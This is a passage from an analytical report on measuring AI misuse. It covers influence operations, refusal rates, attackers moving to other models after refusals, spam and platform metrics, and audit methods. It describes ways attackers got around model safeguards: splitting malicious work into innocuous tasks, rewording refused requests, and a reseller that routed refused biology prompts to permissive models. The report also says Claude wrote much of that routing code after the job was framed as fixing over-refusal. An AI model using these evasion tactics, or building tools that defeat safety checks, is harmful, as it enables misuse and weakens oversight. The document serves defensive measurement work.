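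OpenAI writes that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Linvill gives AI more credit in the Iranian case, because it produced English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he says such an operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. Both can be right, because in Bogus Bylines AI seems to have improved the writing enough to get articles past editors, but not to have produced many more articles than a few fluent writers could have.

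### Operations built on relationships

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but fails for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which an "influence-as-a-service" business used Claude and fake social media personas to promote political narratives for its clients. Anthropic said then that such operations called for new measures centred on "relationship building and community integration", to be used alongside the Breakout Scale.

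The scale can give the same rating to an operation that nobody notices and one that a few hundred people have come to trust. If a persona spends six months answering questions helpfully in a local parents' group and then starts recommending a candidate, the operation is Category 1 because it has stayed in one community on one platform. Tech and Tariffs, whose posts hardly anyone responded to, is also Category 1.

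OpenAI had this difficulty with "VAGue Focus", an operation from its June 2025 report that probably came from China. Its operators posed as journalists and consultants and used ChatGPT to translate messages meant to get information from people, including offers of $2,000 an hour for an interview. OpenAI rated only "the public-facing part", at the low end of Category 2, because it had too little evidence to judge the private approaches, which were the main point of the operation. If even one official had accepted the offer, that could have mattered more than all the public posts.

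The ICML paper proposes a framework that would take account of conversations between individual people and AI, how far fake personas become part of a community, and the information that AI models themselves contain. The paper reports that the new framework measures impact accurately in case studies where the Breakout Scale works poorly. This isn't yet a strong test, because the older scale was already known to have trouble with those cases. There is also no agreed definition of impact to test the framework against. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared the Breakout Scale with several other frameworks and found that they use different terms for what they measure, such as "effect" and "effectiveness".

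Evidence is a harder problem than definitions. Nimmo built the Breakout Scale on things outsiders can see, and they can't see a relationship in private messages. AI developers can see more, because operators often paste the replies they receive into the model. OpenAI could tell from VAGue Focus's requests that few of its targets seemed to have answered. In a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait", the scammers had ChatGPT write status reports listing each victim and the sum they hoped to extract. A developer could count the people who reply to an operation's messages. That count would take volume into account, which the Breakout Scale can't do.

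Volume probably matters more for scams such as Date Bait than for public posts, as it does for phishing emails. OpenAI estimates that Date Bait, which combined an automated chatbot with human scammers, was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. But the company also thinks paid advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men were a key part of getting victims to start talking.

### Which operations get into the reports

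OpenAI's cases show that volume doesn't guarantee reach, because thousands of comments in High Five got almost no response. They also show that an operation can reach a wide audience with little generated text. They don't show how much more reach a typical operation would gain by doubling its output. Estimating that would require a representative sample of operations, and takedown reports include only those that a company detected and decided to publish.

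Detection alone can create a misleading pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 operations use a model and that their volume and reach are unrelated. The developer catches half of the high-volume operations because their traffic looks suspicious. Separately, it catches half of the operations that spread widely because somebody traces their posts back to the developer. It catches 5% of the rest.

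| Output | Reach | Operations | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wide | 100 | 75 |
| High | Narrow | 100 | 50 |
| Low | Wide | 100 | 50 |
| Low | Narrow | 100 | 5 |

Half of the high-volume operations and half of the low-volume ones spread widely among all 400. Among those the developer detected, 60% of the high-volume operations and 91% of the low-volume ones did. Anyone reading the reports would conclude that posting less works better, although volume makes no difference in this example. The contrast between High Five and Dark Clark could be partly due to the same effect.

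Bans also interrupt operations before they can grow. OpenAI thought Sneer Review was at an early stage when it banned the accounts, so the operation's low numbers may partly reflect how quickly the company acted. Skilled operators who avoid detection, and those who run open-weight models on their own machines, don't appear in takedown reports. Leaving out both groups could make influence operations look weaker than they are.

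The amount of output that OpenAI finds online is also a minimum. Investigators look for text that matches what ChatGPT produced, which is harder if somebody has edited it. In both No Bell and Trolling Stone, OpenAI found articles with the em dashes removed, apparently to hide that AI had written them. A more thorough rewrite could have gone undetected.

Companies also choose what to publish for reasons other than reach. OpenAI published a separate report on the two Chinese clusters of June 2026 even though it saw no sign that they had shifted public opinion. It said it did so because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. But the company also had an interest in publicising them, because one opposed the data centres it depends on and a network connected to the other spread false claims about ChatGPT. Reports chosen this way can't show whether influence operations are becoming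 more common or more effective.

Some of the evidence comes from the operators themselves, who have reasons to exaggerate to a boss or a client. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warns against taking "their own claims of impact" at face value. It looked for outside confirmation where it could, such as press coverage of the Peruvian forgery. The figures on Date Bait's victims and income came mainly from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI couldn't verify them.

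These reports do describe individual refusals. For example, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. But the reports don't give the number of requests an operation made or the share the model refused, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a leak rate for any operation. OpenAI could probably do so from its records of the accounts it bans. Counts of requests, refusals and posts found online, even for just 30 operations, would connect refusal rates to reach more directly than any current public data.

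## What attackers did after a refusal

One case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows what happened after a refusal. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an influence operation, and the model refused. The user's later requests showed that the operation had gone ahead anyway.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Under the six-part draft plan, operators would post negative comments about her, use fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and attack her stance on immigration, and stir up anger over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, use American tariffs to distract from Japan's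 relations with China, and spread cheerful comments about Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

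OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so whoever made them probably used another company's model or an open-weight one.

The user's reports described the operators' other resources: 300 staff in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts, and locally run open-weight models, including the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, and it doesn't say what replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The operators may have used one of those models or finished the plan themselves.

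| Way of scoring the case | Result |
|---|---|
| Request to plan the campaign | Refused |
| Requests to edit status reports | Answered |
| Campaign prevented | No; it was running about two weeks later |
| Most views OpenAI found | 4 for a YouTube video, 108 for a meme on Pixiv |
| Accounts removed by platforms | Almost 200 in the first few days, by the user's own count |

ChatGPT refused one of these two requests, so its refusal rate is 50% if the status report counts as a harmful request and 100% if it counts as ordinary editing. Neither figure helps explain why the campaign went ahead and then failed.

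The platforms' removals probably limited the posts' reach more than the refusal did, but the posts might have failed anyway. In another update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Low view counts are also poor reassurance about the unit's other work, which included harassing dissidents, because an abusive message can harm its target even if nobody else reads it.

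### Other wording, other accounts, other models

Displacement is an attacker's move to another model or method after a refusal or a ban. The easiest move is to keep the model and change the request. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building spying tools. The actor then split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development, which Claude's safeguards caught less consistently. The project continued despite the refusals, and its results included a Windows program that logged keystrokes and took screenshots.

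Rewording a refused request sometimes makes the result less useful to the attacker. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but a story that names nobody is less likely to get a particular person arrested.

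Attackers who lose an account can often open another. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The clearest evidence of users switching models after a refusal comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if Claude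 received a prompt it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

Switching models takes no effort for the researchers on that platform, because the software does it for them. Once the router sends the worst prompts elsewhere, they no longer appear in Anthropic's traffic, so Anthropic would count fewer harmful requests even though the researchers are asking for the same things.

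Bans have the same limits as refusals. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the use of Claude in the design work, but the finished platform ran on local models and stayed in use. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction, but he doesn't say how many.

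Some cases look like displacement but may not be. After OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offending on its own service, Anthropic found a Kenyan operator using Claude to generate fake grassroots tweets. The operator may have turned to Claude because of an OpenAI ban, or may have used both services all along. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps divided the work among models, using Claude for conversations, a second model to suggest replies and a third to edit images. Stop News, which OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes as a repeat offender, may have used other companies' tools only because it wanted videos. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so finding two models in one operation is weak evidence that a refusal caused a switch.

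### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do with the alternatives already available. If a user would do harm H with the model's help and H′ with the best alternative, the marginal risk is H − H′. The alternative may be a rival model, an open-weight model or a large staff.

Marginal risk differs from the "uplift" that Anthropic tries to measure, which is how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Claude gave the Malian consultant a lot of uplift because it did the work of an engineering team. Its marginal risk could still be small if another model would have written similar code. OpenAI came closer to a claim about marginal risk in October 2025, when it found no evidence that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". But a model can also add a lot of harm by making familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

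Suppose a share w of refused users switch to the best alternative and the rest give up. The average harm prevented per refused user is then

H − w × H′

With invented values of 10 for H and 9 for H′, each refusal prevents 1.9 units of harm if 90% of refused users switch, and 8.2 units if only 20% do. The developer's refusal rate could be 99% in both cases, because a refusal test measures neither w nor H′.

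Both can also change while the refusal rate stays the same. H′ rises towards H as open-weight models catch up with a given frontier model, and this may already have happened for surveillance. Axios reports that all the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none needed Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

The most permissive model affects an attacker's chance of getting an answer more than the average refusal rate does. If nine of ten equally useful models refuse 99% of harmful requests and the tenth refuses 50%, an attacker who tries each model once has a 54% chance of getting an answer, assuming the refusals are independent. If the other nine developers all raised their refusal rates to 99.9%, they could publish much better numbers, but the attacker's chance would fall only to 50%. If the tenth developer alone raised its refusal rate to 90%, the chance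 would fall to 18%.

If two models would give an attacker exactly the same help, removing only one changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though the attacker needs one of them. Each developer could truthfully argue that its own refusals achieve nothing, and if both acted on that argument, neither would refuse. Marginal risk is useful for judging a single decision while other developers' behaviour stays fixed, but it is a bad way to divide responsibility among developers.

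### What switching costs an attacker

Switching isn't always as easy as it was on the biology platform. Another researcher, who was working on bird flu from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher to use these. It estimates that the help was mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but the mechanism is plausible. H′ was well below H, so the refusals reduced the help the researcher got, even though the researcher never stopped.

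Attackers also go to a lot of trouble to use particular models, which they wouldn't do if the alternatives were just as good. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The two Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although Chinese open-weight models were freely available to them. OpenAI says it can't determine why. They may have wanted more natural English or just been used to ChatGPT.

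The Takaichi campaign made two language mistakes that ChatGPT would probably have caught. Its first hashtag was awkward Japanese, and a more idiomatic version appeared only in November. One of its memes had a title in Chinese. But Qwen might have caught these mistakes too, so they may reflect careless staff more than inferior tools.

Casual abusers may give up, as Musser suspected some propagandists would after a single refusal. The published cases can't show how common this is, because someone who gives up leaves no operation to investigate. If 99 of 100 refused users lost interest and the last one downloaded DeepSeek, only the last could appear in a takedown report. These reports show that determined actors move elsewhere, but they can't be used to estimate w for everyone who gets a refusal.

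I would expect w to be highest for state agencies and commercial operators, who have staff to pay and a job to finish.

### What investigators learn from a refused user

A user who keeps using the service after a refusal can reveal far more than the refused request did. The Takaichi user's status reports described over 100 tactics, from mass posting to forged documents, and led investigators to activity on several platforms. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), Ben Nimmo says the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence operations". In another case, Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the Chinese operators of Sneer Review had also used OpenAI's tools for internal work. According to NPR, the reports that Dark Clark's operators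 wrote for their superiors revealed details of campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

This evidence came from requests that ChatGPT answered. If it had also refused to edit the status reports, its leak rate would have been lower, but the user might have left and OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign went ahead. Help with paperwork may be less useful to the operators than the evidence is to investigators, provided that someone at the company reviews it and acts. The chance of gathering evidence doesn't justify answering dangerous requests.

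A refusal can also start an investigation. The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to the whole reseller platform, and Anthropic shared what it found with other affected AI companies and with governments. Refusal tests don't measure this benefit, which disappears when an attacker switches to a model on a private machine.

### Measuring displacement

An ecosystem-level measure would need to follow users after a refusal, and the easiest place to start is inside a single company. A developer could use its existing logs to sample accounts that received a clear refusal and record how many stopped, how many reworded the request, and how many got equivalent help within, say, 30 days. This would show whether refused users moved to other requests or to the company's other models, which a single refusal rate per model doesn't capture.

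Following users to other companies is harder. Developers would have to match accounts by payment details, phone numbers, network addresses or the text of prompts, without sharing innocent customers' private conversations with each other. The tip about the Kenyan operator shows that companies can already share leads on individual cases. To calculate a rate, they would also have to count all the refused users they looked for, including those they didn't find anywhere else.

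Nobody has logs for open-weight models on private machines. Researchers could estimate H′ by giving the same harmful tasks to every available model, open and closed, and comparing the quality of the best answers. They could partly estimate w from operators' documents, such as the status reports that mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, but these documents come only from operators who got caught.

Even complete records of where people went would not establish that they went there because of a refusal. Researchers need a comparison to show that. When a developer tightens its safeguards for one kind of request on a known date, researchers could check whether that activity falls across all the services they can observe or just moves from one to another. If requests of that kind to Claude fell by 1,000 a week and similar requests to other services rose by 900, displacement would be about 90%, assuming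 nothing else changed that week. The 900 would not include moves to open-weight models, so the true figure could be higher.

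## Counts from whole systems: spam, platforms and AI services

Nobody has yet tracked AI misuse from attempts to victims the way researchers did in 2008 for email spam, where attempts were also nearly free. Social media platforms now estimate how often people see harmful posts across a whole service, and AI companies publish some counts of their own.

### A spam campaign from sending to sale

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a botnet, or network of hacked computers under a criminal's control. Some of Storm's machines relayed orders from the operators' servers to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became relays. When an order passed through, their software changed the links in the emails to lead to imitations of the advertised websites that couldn't take visitors' money or infect their computers.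 The same people would have received the same spam without the study, but with the original links.

They tracked almost 470 million emails in three campaigns. The largest advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Reached an inbox | Unknown | – |
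| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Kanich and colleagues couldn't count the emails that reached inboxes, because they didn't know how each provider filtered its mail. Instead they added their own test addresses to the spammers' lists. Gmail kept 99.993% of the pharmacy emails out of their test inboxes, and Hotmail kept out all of them.

If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the pharmacy emails would have reached an inbox, and 44% of the recipients would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. Most visitors therefore probably used providers with weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many mail domains that seemed to have no effective filter. Each received little of the spam, but together they served a lot of people. Gmail's filter rate was therefore a poor guide to the total, just as one developer's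 refusal rate is a poor guide to total misuse when attackers can choose among models.

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of Storm, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign earned about $7,000 a day, and would earn $3.5 million a year if it ran without pause. With only 28 sales, chance alone makes any yearly figure from about $2.3 million to $5 million plausible. The researchers also assumed that people who reached the checkout would have paid, and they warn against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

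Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, about ten times what the emails earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, with programmers' labour as their main cost. They thought such thin margins might make spammers vulnerable to new defences.

Filters had not stopped spam by then, partly because spammers sent more of it in response. This complicates the formula A × (1 − r), which treats the number of attempts (A) and the refusal rate (r) as independent. If a filter improves from 99% to 99.5% and the spammers double their output, the same number of messages gets through. Attackers who can retry easily might respond to a better refusal rate in the same way.

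### Three banks

In 2011 a larger team that included all the *Spamalytics* researchers looked for the stage of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and grouped them by the business behind them, focusing on medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then made over 100 test purchases, using a new prepaid card each time, so that the card records would show which bank took the money.

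The 76 purchases with records went through just 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

| What the spammer needs | Supply in 2010–2011 | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of providers and millions of hacked machines | From $30 a month, or less for hacked machines |
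| Bank that accepts the payments | 13 banks seen, three of them dominant | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

Four months later, many of the sellers were still using the same banks. Others had switched, almost always to banks the researchers had already identified, and only one new bank appeared. A defender could find a seller's bank with only a few test purchases, while the seller needed days or weeks to replace it. A spam filter's success rate could not have revealed this weakness, because it measures only what happens to messages.

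McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, checked whether disrupting sellers' payments worked. Visa had tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners had begun making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. A seller could replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but one who lost a bank could forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars held by the bank against refunds. After a focused effort to close sellers' accounts, online credit card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. The campaign against pharmacies was less careful and did less damage. Some pharmacy programmes closed, others turned to riskier payment methods and completed fewer orders, and the survivors developed countermeasures.

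### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

The comparison works best for fraud, where criminals have to collect money from their victims and, as Herley argued, the people they need to move it are scarce. Influence operations get their money from a government or a client rather than from their audience, so no bank at the end of the chain can cut off their income.

Defenders also intervene at different points. A spam filter examines a finished message just before it reaches the victim. An AI model usually receives a request for only one piece of the work, which may be as ordinary as a progress report, so even a model that judged harmful text perfectly could miss the misuse.

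The Storm botnet sent emails built from templates, and one in 33,000 led to a website visit. In the German university trial, one in ten people clicked on a personalised AI email. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because filters blocked most of Storm's emails. But AI can make each attempt more effective as well as cheaper, so the low conversion rates of 2008 offer little reassurance about phishing now.

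For measurement, the main difference between the Storm botnet and AI models is how much outsiders can observe. Kanich and colleagues could observe Storm because any infected machine could relay the botnet's orders. Requests to a commercial AI model go to the developer's servers, where outsiders can't count them, and requests to an open-weight model may never leave the attacker's computer.

### Counting what people see

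Years ago, Facebook faced a version of the refusal-rate problem with the "proactive rate" it used to publicise. This was the share of the rule-breaking content it acted on that it had found before users reported it. For hate speech the rate passed 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The denominator left out content that neither Facebook nor its users noticed, so the rate could have been 97% even if Facebook missed most of the hate speech on its site.

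Facebook considers prevalence its most important measure. Prevalence is the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. The company estimates it by sampling views and labeling what people saw. Facebook (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

Because Facebook samples views, a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that ten people see. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in half an hour. A measure of removal speed would rate the first case as better.

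YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube also samples views and has reviewers label the videos. When it introduced the measure in April 2021, it reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

Measuring rates this low takes a lot of labelling. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views will contain five violations on average, but it could easily contain two or nine. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 770,000 labelled views. A platform can label fewer views by sampling suspicious content more heavily and then giving each suspicious view less weight in the average.

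Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Meta says prevalence stayed about the same in most areas, with two exceptions.

| Content | End of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

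Meta says language models helped it remove more nudity, and it attributes the rise in violent content to world events. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the rate for violent content on Facebook was 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024, so it has roughly tripled since then.

Some of that increase may come from a change in labelling, since prevalence, as much as a refusal rate, depends on who or what judges the content. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes an earlier Meta report that attributed increases in several categories, including violent content, largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. The next figures may not be comparable either, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will start using AI to help measure prevalence.

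### A rate that can stay still while exposures double

Prevalence measures reach, but it is still a rate. The number of harmful exposures is

prevalence × total views

Suppose a platform has 100 billion views a day and a prevalence of 0.05%, so people see rule-breaking content 50 million times a day. If total views double and prevalence stays the same, that number rises to 100 million, yet the platform could truthfully report no change in prevalence. Publishing total views alongside prevalence would reveal the increase, but the main findings in Meta's 2026 report are all percentages.

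Prevalence is nevertheless much harder for cheap AI to distort than a refusal rate, because a script can send a model a hundred times as many requests but can't make people look at a hundred times as many posts. If AI fills a platform with harmful posts that nobody sees, neither prevalence nor the number of exposures changes. If people see the harmful posts instead of harmless ones, prevalence rises. The main exception is fake accounts that view one another's posts, unless the platform removes those views from its count.

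One person can also account for many views. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives the example of someone who sees the same post every morning for a week, which counts as seven views but one viewer. Fifty million harmful views could mean that 50 million people each saw one harmful post, or that a million people each saw 50. The second case might be much worse if the posts promoted self-harm, so a platform should publish the number of viewers as well as the number of views.

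A more basic weakness of prevalence is that it can miss influence operations, because the deception lies in who posted the content. A reviewer who sees a short comment praising President Marcos has no reason to mark it as a violation. A platform could therefore report a low prevalence of rule-breaking content even if fake accounts posted many of its political comments. To measure this, it would have to sample views and then investigate the accounts that posted the content, which takes much longer than reading a post.

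### What AI companies publish

The closest equivalent for an AI service would be the share of all conversations in which the model gave harmful help. Anthropic and OpenAI publish counts of the misuse they caught, but neither includes this share in its main transparency pages.

Anthropic reported its bans for the second half of 2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and continued the series in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition covers the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition covers the first half of 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

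| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, but Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or break the bans down by reason. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that people can lose their accounts for being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country, as well as for misuse. The total would therefore count a teenager who wanted help with homework the same as a criminal who wanted ransomware.

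The higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, though it could also have become more willing to reverse a ban. At least 42,000 bans were wrong, if Anthropic was right to overturn them. If the other banned users were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal.

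Meta has a better way to estimate such errors. It samples the content it acted on and checks how much of it broke the rules (*Precision*, 2025). In the first half of 2026, about 91% of its actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Anthropic could check a random sample of bans in the same way, including those that nobody appealed.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no total for banned accounts. It does count reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives companies' reports of suspected child abuse. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports.

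ChatGPT and Claude have different numbers of users, who upload different things, so the eightfold difference in reports doesn't mean that ChatGPT has eight times as much abuse. Most of Anthropic's reports (12,614) came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. These reports record what users sent to Claude, so they are almost no help in estimating how often Claude answers harmful requests.

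The EU's Digital Services Act requires more standardised reports, but they cover only parts of these services. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Search, and Anthropic's report covers certain features of Claude.ai.

### The share of use that is malicious

Public estimates of how much AI use is malicious are weak. Aharon, in *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, examined 13,455 conversations for the AI security company Knostic and found no policy violations in 99.06% of them, which leaves about 126 with a violation. Users had chosen to make these conversations public, which a fraudster is unlikely to do, so the true share of malicious use could be higher.

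OpenAI has offered a comparison instead of a share. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports the company's statement that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than scammers use it to run them. This is good news, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm from scams than it enables, because someone who checks a suspicious message protects one person, while a scammer can send the text from one conversation to thousands.

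OpenAI came closest to useful disclosure on a different subject, its users' mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, and OpenAI cautioned that its estimates were rough.

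These people were not misusing ChatGPT, but the same format would work for misuse. Judging progress requires both the percentage, which shows how rare the problem is, and the number of people, which shows how large it is. OpenAI also reported that it had reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. If the reduction was 65% and the number of these conversations then doubled, the number of unsatisfactory responses would fall by only 30%. If the number of conversations tripled, there would be slightly more unsatisfactory responses than before.

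### More abuse or better detection?

Unlike a rate, a count does increase with volume. But it includes only what the company detected. If M accounts are abusive and the company catches a share d of them, the published count is

d × M

The count alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold because more people broke the rules or because Anthropic caught a larger share of them. Since no company can catch more than 100%, better detection could explain the whole increase only if Anthropic was catching less than about 13% of these accounts in late 2025.

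Better detection probably explains a large part of the rise in OpenAI's reports to NCMEC. TechStory reports that OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later. The company attributed the 79-fold rise partly to investments it had made in late 2024. By the same calculation, better detection could explain the whole rise only if OpenAI had been reporting less than 1.3% of what it should have. That is possible for a service with new ways to upload images and little automatic scanning, but growth in use must also have contributed.

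A company can also change what it counts. In August 2025 Anthropic's page described bans for violating its usage policy. By January 2026 the description also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have banned people for those reasons all along, but readers can't tell whether the totals before and after the change cover the same things. Totals for reports of child abuse material are also hard to interpret, since OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image.

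The number of accounts is also a poor proxy for the number of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. At 20,000 accounts each, 570 such networks could explain all 11.4 million bans. Because resellers can replace banned accounts, better detection can increase M. If Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts every week instead of every month, the reseller opens four times as many, and the count rises fourfold even though the abuse has not changed.

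More detailed counts have the same selection problem as takedown reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so the 832 are neither a full count of the accounts it banned for hacking nor a random sample of them.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. Abusers may have given up, or they may have learned to avoid detection or moved to a model on a private machine.

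### Random audits

A developer could measure misuse more directly by sampling its own traffic, much as Facebook samples views. Anthropic did something similar for a different kind of harm when it searched 1.5 million anonymised conversations for cases where Claude might undermine users' beliefs or choices (Orland 2026, *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?*). These cases were a small share of conversations but potentially numerous. If harmful help occurred in 0.05% of conversations, a random sample of 1.5 million would contain about 750 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% of its value.

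The cases that existing detectors miss are the hardest to find. Suppose a service has a billion conversations a week and gives harmful help in 500,000 of them. Its detector flags 10 million conversations, which include 400,000 of the harmful ones. An auditor who reads 10,000 flagged conversations will find about 400 harmful ones, and can estimate the total in that group to within about 10%. The other 100,000 harmful conversations are among the 990 million that the detector didn't flag. Reading 10,000 of those will turn up one on average, and none more than a third of the time.

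The auditor should therefore spend most of the effort on traffic that looks innocent. A million unflagged conversations would contain about 100 harmful ones, enough for an estimate within about 20%. That is too many conversations for people to read, but a language model could screen them. If the model wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, it will add about 1,000 false alarms, leaving about 1,100 conversations for people to check, which a small team could manage.

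Even careful readers will overlook misuse that looks like ordinary work. Auditors can estimate how much by running test accounts, as Kanich and colleagues did with email addresses. If a red team secretly ran 200 accounts that behaved like known influence operations, and the company banned 50 of them, d would be about 25%. A published total of 10,000 bans for influence operations would then suggest about 40,000 such accounts. The estimate depends on how closely the test accounts resemble real ones, and 40,000 would be too low if real operators were more careful than the red team.

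Two separate detection methods can provide another estimate. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 1,000 abusive accounts and tips from outside researchers lead to 500, of which 100 are on both lists. The tips found 10% of the accounts that monitoring had found. If they also found 10% of all abusive accounts, there must be about 5,000:

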